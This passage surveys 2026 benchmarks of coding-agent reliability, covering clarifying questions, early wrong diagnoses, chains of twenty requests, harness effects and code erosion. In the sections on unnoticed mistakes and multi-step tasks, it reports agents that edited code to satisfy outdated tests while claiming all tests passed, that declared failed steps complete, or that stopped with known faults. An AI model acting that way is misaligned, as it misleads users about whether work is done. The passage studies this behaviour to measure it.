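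An agent that stops to ask about every open detail loses much of its value, because people use coding agents largely so that they can leave them to work.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, built a benchmark that takes the user's time into account. They removed or blurred information in 750 small programming problems, let models question a scripted user, and scored how much of the missing information each model recovered and how soon:

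$$\text{EAR}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in R}\frac{1}{\log_2(\text{turn}(p)+1)}$$

$P$ is the set of missing facts, $R$ is the set of those the model recovered, and $\text{turn}(p)$ is the conversation turn in which it recovered $p$. If a problem is missing a sort order and a data type, a model that recovers both in the first turn scores 1. A model that recovers one in the first turn and the other in the second scores about 0.82. A model that recovers only the sort order, in the first turn, scores 0.5.

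On ClarEval, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing facts in an average of 1.5 turns and scored 0.72. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder each recovered 64%, but Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns and scored 0.37, while Qwen3-Coder took 1.6 turns and scored 0.46. So models can cause a user quite different amounts of trouble for the same information. However, these are older models tested on function-sized problems. The score also counts turns rather than questions, so a message with ten questions lowers it no more than a message with one. And because every problem in ClarEval is unclear, the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model asks needless questions about a clear request.

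Often the agent can state an assumption and continue. The shop agent could have reported that it changed the test rather than the function because all three callers count in cents. The user can check that quickly and reverse it easily. Continuing on a stated assumption is reasonable when the agent has looked for evidence and a wrong guess is easy to undo. It is riskier when the guess affects customers' payments, or when hours of further work will depend on it, because an early mistake can carry over into later requests. AM-Bench gives no credit for a clearly stated assumption that turns out wrong, and ClarEval scores only questions, so neither benchmark shows how well this approach works for users.

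### Wrong causes, early in the run

Once an agent starts work, it has to explain what it sees, and a wrong explanation can do as much damage as a misread request. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They collected 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, from seven models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked up to three steps:

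- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure
- the point of no return, after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign of failure, if there was one

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run and decided the final ones.

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to set up a shared folder at a fixed location. It sent a command that created the folder and then used sudo, a program for running commands with full permissions, to add a user group. The system returned an error because the machine had no sudo program. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, and built everything in its home directory. That directory belonged to the administrator account, so the agent probably already had full permissions.

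Zhao and colleagues call this a false premise. It was the most common type of decisive error, at 30.7% of failed runs, followed by lack of knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). They judged that 57.9% of decisive errors came from misusing or failing to check information available to the agent.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return at about step 12 and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return, during which the agent could still correct itself, was only one step. Subtracting the two medians gives about five steps instead, because the result can differ from the median of the gaps in individual runs. For example, if three runs have their decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 20 and their points of no return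 at steps 12, 8 and 20, the medians are 7 and 12, but the gaps are 10, 1 and 0, with a median of 1.

The gaps varied a lot, with no step in between in 39% of failed runs and more than ten in 239 runs. Zhao and colleagues report a delay of "around 10" steps between the decisive error and the first visible sign, but this is also a difference between medians, so the typical delay within a run could be shorter or longer.

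The label "point of no return" means only that the agent did not recover afterwards, though perhaps it could have. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, with a median of 21 steps left. This resembles thrashing on one file, except that the agent's diagnosis was wrong and more edits of the same kind were unlikely to help.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat different picture. The introduction gives a total of 2,620 runs, but the benchmark counts add up to 2,518: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and 102 from a biology benchmark. People marked the first mistake in each run, and the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench data also include a correct or incorrect label for every step. An AI judge then sorted the mistakes by type.

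Reasoning and planning errors were the most common first mistakes, at 46%. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it on their own only about one time in seven. Feedback seems to matter a great deal. On SWE-bench, where failing tests and error messages can expose a bad edit, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of cases. On Terminal-Bench, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task in only 19% of cases. Rahman and colleagues treat these recovery figures as directional because they come from smaller samples.

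Mistakes also came in clusters. On SWE-bench, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. Each mistake could be making the next more likely, but the agent could also make several mistakes in a row because that part of the task is hard.

Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failed run, but Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of their failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

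### Rerunning failed attempts from the middle

Both studies depend on people or models reading a finished run and judging where it went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such judgments by restoring a failed run to an earlier step and letting the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of

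$$V(h_t)=\Pr[\text{success}\mid h_t,\ \text{remaining steps}]$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. If $V$ falls sharply between two steps, the agent lost the task there. In one run on matplotlib, the drawing library, nine of 32 continuations succeeded from just before step 6, and none of 32 succeeded from just after it. Step 6 was a harmless-looking search command that turned the agent's attention to the wrong class.

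Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed SWE-bench Verified runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, using 15,576 continuations in total. They then asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, to mark the first mistake in each run, using Rahman and colleagues' instructions. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step where it fell most. A human annotator was not clearly better. The researchers tested ten of the steps the annotator marked, and the chance of success did not fall at five of them.

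Hindsight labels from a single reader are therefore unreliable about the exact step. This doesn't refute the labels in the other two studies, which had two human annotators per run, but it is a reason to treat "step 7" as approximate. The reruns are also noisy. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step of the largest fall only 28% of the time.

The reruns do support the broader claim that agents go wrong early. The largest fall came at a median of 28% of the way through a run, close to the earlier figure of step 7 of 27, or about a quarter. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. A checkpoint of working code wouldn't help in most of these cases, because the agent hadn't written any yet. The reruns also suggest gradual failure rather than a single turning point, since in 30 of the 47 runs no one step accounted for half of the loss.

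### Conflicts the agent has already noticed

Some agents write down the evidence against their own explanation and carry on. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies runs in which an agent names a conflict in its reasoning and then acts without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out which variables influence one another, given that nothing influences a variable called U. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction, then wrote code to reverse the arrows without looking into why they had come out wrong, and the run failed.

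Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 Terminal-Bench runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and flagged this pattern in 16. Of those 16, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. With a second agent model, Gemma4-31B, 9 of 12 flagged runs failed, compared with 17 of 31 unflagged runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

Even the first result may have less to do with unresolved conflicts than it appears. Nobody checked the flags against human judgment, and counting words such as "but", "wait" and "however" predicted failure nearly as well. Of the 16 runs with the most such words, 14 failed. An agent may produce more of these words, and more flagged conflicts, on tasks that are too hard for it.

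Pandya and colleagues deliberately exclude agents that admit they are unsure and then take the best available option. By their definition, an agent resolves the conflict if it states its assumption and gives a reason for it. Detecting a reason is easier than judging whether it is good. The agent working on cattrs also had a reason, so it might well have passed this test.

### Going back to an earlier choice

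Agents sometimes change course without help. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, in a median of five steps. Before the point of no return, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs. But an agent may recover by just fixing a typing mistake or finding a third approach, without returning to an idea it had dropped.

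Wang and Zhang come closer to testing whether an agent can return to an earlier plan. Their method, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. The first message is written as if the task's maintainers wanted to know where and why the agent has departed from a requirement, so that they could revise the description. The next message drops the pretence and asks the agent to list the alternatives to each choice and check them against the task. On the cattrs task, the agent went back to its first plan, found a way to keep the error message as well, and passed all 69 tests.

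On DeepSWE, SATISFIX raised pass@1 from 44.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 53.3% to 57.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asking Luna to review its plan for mistakes at the same point gave 44.2%, compared with 43.4% without help in the comparable run. It seems easier to get an agent to report a compromise than to admit an error, although that comparison rests on one run of each method. Reopening many choices at once may do harm. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more choices, it solved 44.4% with SATISFIX and 54.2% without it.

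These results cover one interruption, before any code exists. A study could measure this directly in long sessions by recording each explanation the agent considered and counting how often it returned to one after hours of work on another. None of these studies did that. Their runs were mostly tens of steps long, and they did not vary the length of the history separately from the task, so they can't show whether a long session makes an agent less likely to return to an earlier explanation.

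The other option is to start again. Shen and colleagues chose 30 failed runs in which starting over looked better than continuing at some step, on average seven steps in. They restarted each run eight times, allowing only the number of steps that remained in the original. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing. But finding those steps had taken hundreds of reruns per failure, too many for an agent to do in practice.

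Signals that were easier to obtain did worse. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting wherever an AI judge reported a mistake would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. They estimate that restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered it by 7 points. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the task's requirements and the beginning of a run. It detected only 28.8% of the runs that were already past the point of no return, and it seldom flagged a run before that point.

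## Twenty requests in a row on one codebase

The shop agent's division by 100 passes its test today, but next week another request may add refunds on top of it.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much such mistakes harm later work. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, and let each model try every chain eight times. On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains.

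### Building and grading a chain

Each chain follows a real stretch of a project's history. A program went through the commits (the developers' saved changes) from oldest to newest and grouped them until a group changed both the source code and the tests. A group became a request only if its new tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' new code. A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, then described the required behaviour from the tests, the commit messages and any linked bug reports, without seeing the developers' code. Three models from different companies had to accept the same wording as sufficient. The developers' patches also had to pass every hidden test at all twenty points in the chain.

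The agent receives one description at a time, edits the project and decides when to submit the work as done. A grader in a separate container then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, except tests of behaviour the developers later replaced. If the request's own tests fail, Cuadron and Gupta call the failure a silent miss, because the agent has reported the work as done. The grader also records any regressions. The agent never receives the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests passed.

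Each request also starts a new conversation, which contains the new description and nothing from the earlier requests. The agents typically made between 9 and 37 model calls per request, depending on the model. The projects are small too, with a median of 1,232 lines of code at the start of a chain. At ten tokens a line, that is about 12,000 tokens, or roughly 1% of a million-token window, so in most cases the agents could have read the whole program. An overfull context window therefore can't be the main reason they fail these chains.

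### Small error rates over twenty requests

Cuadron and Gupta report two main scores. The final score, pass@1, counts a chain as complete if the project passes every hidden test after request 20, even if the agent had to repair something that broke along the way. The strict score also requires every request to pass when the agent submits it, with no regression at any point.

| Model | Final score | Strict score | Attempts with a regression |
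|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

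The drop from 95% to 51% is less dramatic than it sounds. The 95% seems to be the success rate when a request starts from the developers' own code, which ranged from 93.2% to 96.5% across the ten models. Suppose an agent has the same chance $h$ of failing at each request, and no mistake ever affects a later one. Then

$$\Pr[\text{no failure in 20 requests}]=(1-h)^{20}$$

Even if earlier mistakes do no lasting harm, an agent with a 3% chance of failing each request has a 54% chance ($0.97^{20}$) of completing all twenty without a mistake. With a 5% chance of failure per request, that falls to 36%, and with 6% it falls to 29%.

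This formula comes within three points of the strict score for all ten models. In chains with no failures so far, the chance of a first failure was about 2.8% per request for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6% for Opus 4.8. From these rates, the formula gives 56.8% and 28.7%, while the strict scores on the first attempt were 55.7% and 27.5%.

The fit is good because the strict score measures the same thing as the formula, namely the chance that the first failure hasn't happened yet. It doesn't prove that the failure rate stays constant. GPT-6 Astra's rate doubled, from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five, and the formula was still off by only 2.9 points. (Whether error rates change with the length of a run is a question for experiments that control the length.)

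The final score doesn't fit the formula, because it also depends on what happens after the first failure. Of 1,697 first-attempt chains that broke at some point, 360 passed every test by the end. These repairs put each model's final score 10 to 15 points above its strict score. But only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those usually did so within one or two requests.

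The formula also treats all chains as equally hard, which they aren't. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 44 chains and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of each kind would be below one. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from particular requests.

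Some of it may come from the benchmark. An AI judge re-ran the most doubtful failures and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the description or conflicted with it. No person has checked those labels or the descriptions. But in 4,614 of the 4,787 cases, another model or attempt had passed the same request from a correct starting point, so few of the requests were impossible.

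### Correct code and unnoticed mistakes

Agents failed 6.6% of requests when the project contained no earlier failure and 15.8% when it did. The gap has at least three possible explanations: agents might write code that is hard to build on, the earlier failure might get in the way, or the chain of requests might be difficult.

To test the first reason, Cuadron and Gupta had models work through the opening requests of a chain, retrying each one until it passed its hidden tests. They then compared how well the models handled the next request on their own code and on the developers' code. On average, the models did one point worse on their own code, and the largest drop was 3.6 points, for Claude Opus 5. Agents' code therefore seems to be nearly as good a base as human code, provided it is correct. Its structure may still decline, though, because tests can't detect whether code becomes harder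 to read or change. The experiment also probably favours easier projects, because it included a model's work on a project only if the model got every opening request right. Fable 5 never managed this in 46 of the 140 projects.

To measure the effect of a mistake, Cuadron and Gupta took cases where an agent had wrongly submitted a request as done. They then issued the next request as if nothing had happened and counted only failures of that request's own tests. For three models, they also ran the same next requests starting from the developers' code.

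| Model | Failures after a correct request | Failures after an unnoticed miss | Same requests as in the previous column, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The first two columns alone would exaggerate the harm, since requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, they were harder even when the models started from the developers' code. The last two columns compare like with like, and there the broken code adds 9 to 19 points. The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the differences for the other two models are too large for that. This is the best evidence so far that one mistake makes the next more likely, which is a stronger kind of compounding than the formula above assumes.

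### How one request undid another

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure included a regression, meaning it broke something that had worked, and in 38.5% the regression was the only damage, since the new request's own tests all passed. Of these regressions, 85% broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back.

Cuadron and Gupta trace one of them in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer writes above a function to give it extra behaviour. One registers the function as a command, another adds an argument to it, and the third adds an option. The description also required the argument and option decorators to register a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this correctly, and the request passed.

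Request 9 was to let all three decorators stack on one function, with the command decorator completing the registration. The description said nothing about using a decorator alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, now in a fresh conversation, read the existing code and noted that each decorator registered its own command. It then sensibly searched the project's history for "prior compatibility expectations". It found that the decorators had been "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded there was no earlier behaviour to preserve.

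So the agent rewrote the argument and option decorators so that they only stored information for the command decorator. It tested the stacked form, all 41 of the project's application tests passed, and it submitted after 15 model calls. The new hidden test passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed because an argument or option decorator used alone no longer registered anything. Those two tests kept failing through the end of the chain.

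This agent had the relevant code in view, looked for earlier commitments and understood what would change, so it did not narrow its focus in the usual sense. It treated the old behaviour as disposable because the code was new. It also could not have known that somebody had asked for that behaviour, since the description of request 8 was gone and the hidden tests were never in the project. Even so, five of the ten models passed request 9 on their first attempt, so the code alone was enough warning for some of them.

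In a second case with a similar cause, Fable 5 was working on lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language, when it found two failing tests unrelated to its request. The tests were out of date because the developers had rewritten them as part of request 2, and the new versions existed only in the grader. Fable 5 changed the program to satisfy the old tests and reported that all 87 tests passed, but the change broke the behaviour that requests 2 and 3 had asked for. It fixed this at request 7.

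### Working without a memory

In both cases, the agent lacked a record of what earlier requests had required. Most developers would have at least a partial one, because they normally keep the tests for a new feature in the project. BOBA-Bench hides those tests and instructs agents not to modify the existing ones.

Cuadron and Gupta tried leaving the tests from earlier requests in the project. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed the next request 5% to 7% of the time in this experiment. Leaving the tests in raised success by 4 to 5 points, so it may have prevented most of the failures. The tests may have helped partly by revealing names and conventions that the next hidden tests relied on.

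Keeping one continuous conversation also seems to help. In earlier runs, Cuadron and Gupta kept the same conversation going through the whole chain. Fable 5 passed all twenty requests as it went in 65.7% of those chains, compared with a strict score of 36.4% on its first attempt with fresh conversations. The figures were 52.1% and 36.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and 48.2% and 32.9% for Kimi K3. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of runs followed different rules and may have used different model settings. But if long histories were the main problem, the continuous conversations should have scored lower.

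Starting a new conversation doesn't help an agent recover from broken code either. When Cuadron and Gupta restored the project to the point just after a miss and opened a new conversation, Fable 5 failed the next request 4.1 points more often than when it continued the old one. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about the same either way. At this scale, losing the conversation history seems to do more harm than keeping too much of it. But these projects are far smaller than most commercial ones, and a twenty-request conversation about a large system would contain much more text.

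### Agents as judges of finished code

In the fresh-conversation runs, agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but this made almost no difference to how often their mistakes went unnoticed. Submissions that followed a passing test run were silent misses 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that misreads a request usually writes tests based on the same misreading.

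A second model might do better. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed everything, without knowing who had written it, and could write and run tests of their own. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One way to score such a reviewer is Youden's $J$:

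$$J=\text{share of wrong code rejected}+\text{share of correct code accepted}-1$$

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer who accepts everything or flips a coin scores 0. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 0.15, accepting 92% of the correct code and 77% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter but scored only 0.01, because it accepted 42% of the correct code and 40% of the wrong code. The GPT models were also more lenient with their own work. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models.

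This was a hard test. An agent had already examined each wrong implementation and believed it was finished, so the easy mistakes were gone. Some of these implementations were probably correct, since the AI judge blamed many failures on the hidden tests. Models may still be useful as code reviewers, but the result shows that a second model's approval is weak evidence that a finished request is correct.

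Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, found a similar weakness in a different way. They looked for pairs of changes in open-source projects in which the first introduced a defect and the second repaired it, a median of 88 days later. In one pair, a contributor changed how pytest, a testing tool, recognises a Python environment. The new method missed environments created by the popular tool conda, so pytest began picking up test files from installed packages.

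Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the first change as a task, then tested for both the requested behaviour and the later defect. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the 212 tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect. When told about the defect, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, so they could nearly always write the code but seldom anticipated the problem. Telling Claude Opus 5 to look ahead raised its score by 11 points, but such instructions often made agents worse at the original task. Popular code-review instructions didn't help.

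The benchmark includes only defects that human developers and reviewers had also missed, so the 14.8% is weak evidence of how agents compare with people. The gap between 14.8% and 91.2% is more useful, because it suggests that a small amount of outside information could help agents a great deal.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta tested how little information the agent needed to repair its work. If any of the chain's hidden tests failed after a request, the agent got one extra round before the next request. It received the description again, with a message saying that external verification had failed and that it should repair the project. The message didn't identify the failing test or describe the fault.

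Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Every model improved, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22.1 for GLM-5.3. For three of the ten models, the gain was small enough to be chance. In related experiments with continuous conversations, requests that followed a successful repair failed about as rarely as those that followed a correct request. This comparison is only suggestive, because the mistakes that agents managed to repair may have been the milder ones.

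The repairs also introduced regressions. The share of chains with at least one rose by 3 to 9 points for every model, and the average rose from about 35% to 41%. Each repair took place in a fresh conversation, so the agent had to work out what it had built before it could fix it. The strict score hardly changed because the repairs came too late to count toward it. The extra rounds added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain.

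The message can do harm even when the work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta sent some agents false alarms. The needless repairs that followed broke the work less than 2% of the time in continuous conversations, but broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases in fresh ones. An agent is more likely to damage its code when the reasons for that code are no longer in its context.

Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round when given the test names, compared with 16.8% after one round of the bare message and 28.8% after four. Naming the tests also led to broken tests in more rounds, 12.0% compared with 7.2% for the bare message.

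The 59% is an upper limit on what this kind of message can achieve, since the verdict came from the same hidden tests that graded the chain. A real user trying out a feature will miss some faults and complain about some things that work. But they can usually describe what went wrong, which probably helps more than a perfectly reliable "no".

### Longer steps, and models from early 2026

BOBA-Bench uses modest requests, with a median of 73 changed lines in the developers' version. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses much larger ones. Its 69 tasks have 5 to 15 steps each, and the agent has two to four hours for every step. One task is to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then update it release by release to version 5.5. The tasks cover nine languages, a wider range than BOBA-Bench covers.

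Claude Opus 5.5 again did best. It passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of the tasks. On 38 of the 69 tasks, none of the nine models passed every step. The compounding formula underestimates Opus 5.5's completion rate here. With a 56.8% chance at every step, it would complete about 1% of eight-step tasks. It did much better because it tends to pass all the steps of some tasks and fail most of the steps of others.

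Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. That gap is far wider than BOBA-Bench's but is weaker evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. Hard tasks have many hard steps in a row, so an agent can fail several without one failure causing the next. Most of the graders also re-test earlier behaviour, so a fault left over from one step can fail the next one automatically. BOBA-Bench separates these explanations by running the later steps from a correct solution as a control, which Zeng and colleagues didn't do.

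Their reading of failed runs does show how an agent can treat a fault in earlier code as correct behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a library for three-dimensional scan data and saw its program output "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous step did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

Agents typically stopped early on the steps they failed, and only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem, and in another 26% it listed specific faults and stopped anyway. Runs that passed a step took about as long as runs that failed it, so longer sessions were not associated with more failures. The successful runs differed mainly in what they checked their work against. On a task about encrypted connections,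 a successful Opus 5.5 run found and built an independent test suite and fixed the bugs it exposed, while a failed Gemini 4 Argon run compared its program only with one existing implementation.

Earlier, in March, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks, each covering an average of 233 days of a Python project's history. One agent looked at the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, a second agent implemented them, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

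In BOBA-Bench, 57% to 77% of attempts were free of regressions. Models have probably improved since March, but the two benchmarks are too different to say by how much. The agents in SWE-CI had an advantage, because one of them could see which tests were failing, but they still kept breaking working code. A failing test lets an agent respond to a regression only after it has happened.

### Two findings about harnesses

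Cuadron and Gupta found no sign that a better harness would prevent these failures. They ran most of their experiments in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness, and then repeated 58 chains with four models in three fuller ones (Codex CLI, OpenHands and pi). None of the twelve combinations completed more chains than the same model did in mini-swe-agent. The choice of harness can still affect results, since GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was 29 points lower in Codex CLI, though GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in OpenHands.

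*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) reported a more hopeful result. Agents built a small web server for storing data and then changed it up to 100 times. Each request combined five changes, and a run ended at the first request the agent couldn't get right. With two retries and detailed error messages, the open model GLM-5 lasted 57.0 requests on average in the OpenCode harness but only 15.1 in a version of mini-swe-agent. The stronger models lasted up to six times as long in the best harness as in the worst.

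The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. StaminaBench keeps one session going, so the harness has to handle and compact a long history, and some harnesses did that badly. Two models tried to call tools during compaction, which OpenCode treats as an error, and this ended 5 of one model's 20 runs and 8 of the other's. OpenHands' safeguard against repeated messages ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs. BOBA-Bench starts a new session for every request, so faults like these have less time to develop.

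Without feedback, the best pairing in StaminaBench was GLM-5 in mini-swe-agent, at 6.2 requests, ahead of OpenCode at 4.5. OpenCode had its large lead only when agents could retry after seeing an error message. Even with retries, GLM-5 in OpenCode fell from 57.0 requests to 10.7 when it was told only that something had failed.

Without feedback, the results on the two benchmarks are more similar than they look. An agent that passes each request with probability $p$ will pass $p/(1-p)$ requests on average before its first failure, so an average of 6.2 means $p$ is about 0.86. Each request contains five changes, so the success rate per change is roughly 97%, which is within the range of per-request success rates in BOBA-Bench.

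Long sessions probably don't fully explain the harness effects. Cuadron and Gupta also compared harnesses in continuous conversations, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and found no clear difference, though they could rule out only effects larger than about 21 points. Their models are newer than those in StaminaBench and may be less affected by a clumsy harness. Running current models through all 100 requests would help settle this, but Sobal and colleagues estimated that one set of 20 runs with GPT-5.5 would cost about $22,700.

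## Programs that agents extend again and again

Hidden tests can show that a program works but not how hard it will be to change. The agents in the chains of twenty requests also had help with structure, because they were adding to projects that people had designed. An agent that starts with an empty folder has to choose the structure itself, and every later request has to fit that structure.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 problems of this kind, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints. At the first, the agent writes a small program. At each later one, it receives new requirements and has to extend its own earlier code. The requirements describe only what a user can observe, such as commands and output, and the agent chooses how to organize the files and functions. Each checkpoint starts a fresh session,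 so the agent has to work out its earlier decisions from the code. It never sees the hidden tests or its results.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure decline in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than its number of branches and loops. Each function $f$ gets a "mass" that combines its complexity with its length in lines of code (SLOC):

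$$\text{mass}(f)=\text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion}=\frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

A low erosion score doesn't guarantee that a program is simple. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. If a programmer splits the large function into four pieces of 25 lines, each with a complexity of about 5, erosion drops to zero, although the program still makes the same decisions.

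Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity}=\frac{|\text{flagged lines}\cup\text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If a 1,000-line program has 200 flagged lines and 150 duplicated ones, and 50 lines are both, its verbosity is 0.30. (Duplicate code also appeared when sixteen agents built a C compiler.)

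### A search tool over five checkpoints

One of the problems, code_search, is to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to search Python files for exact text or regular expressions (text patterns). A short loop is enough to go through each file and rule, check whether the rule is exact text or a regular expression, and run that kind of search.

The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The loop barely changes, because plain text search works the same way in any language. The agent only has to add support for more file extensions and a way to specify which languages each rule applies to.

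At the third checkpoint, the tool must support patterns with placeholders, such as a call to `print` with any single argument. Text search can't match these reliably because the argument may contain brackets and commas, so the tool now has to parse each language. The agent could reorganise the program around a common interface, with one component per language, or add a third branch to the loop. The extra branch is less work and may pass all the tests.

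The fourth checkpoint adds rules that select parts of the parsed code, along with automatic fixes. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java, which have to work with the parsing that the previous two checkpoints introduced. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, one function had grown to 117 lines by then, with a branch for each kind of rule followed by special cases for handling the matches. An agent has to understand most of that function before it can add a language to the program.

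In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to another problem, a command-line resource manager called forge, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose at every checkpoint, from 13 to 92. At first, the function read the user's options with a few calls to a standard Python library. By the end, the agent had replaced these calls with a handwritten loop that had a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options, so changing how the program reads options now means editing fourteen branches.

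### How far the fifteen models got

No model solved any problem from end to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196). This score is strict because a checkpoint counts only if the program passes every test for it and for all earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests for new requirements counted, and 66.8% when only the core tests counted, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly.

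Structural erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7, partly because the programs grew. The mean cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the first checkpoint to the last.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The gap is large, but the conditions were different. The basic prompt was for a program that "100% solves the specification" and included the sentence "That is all you need to do," whereas people who maintain a public project have to keep it readable for others. A new program also has few functions, so a single large one can largely determine its score. The claim that agents' code erodes five times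 as fast per step is even harder to interpret, because a checkpoint does not represent the same amount of work as the gap between two sampled commits.

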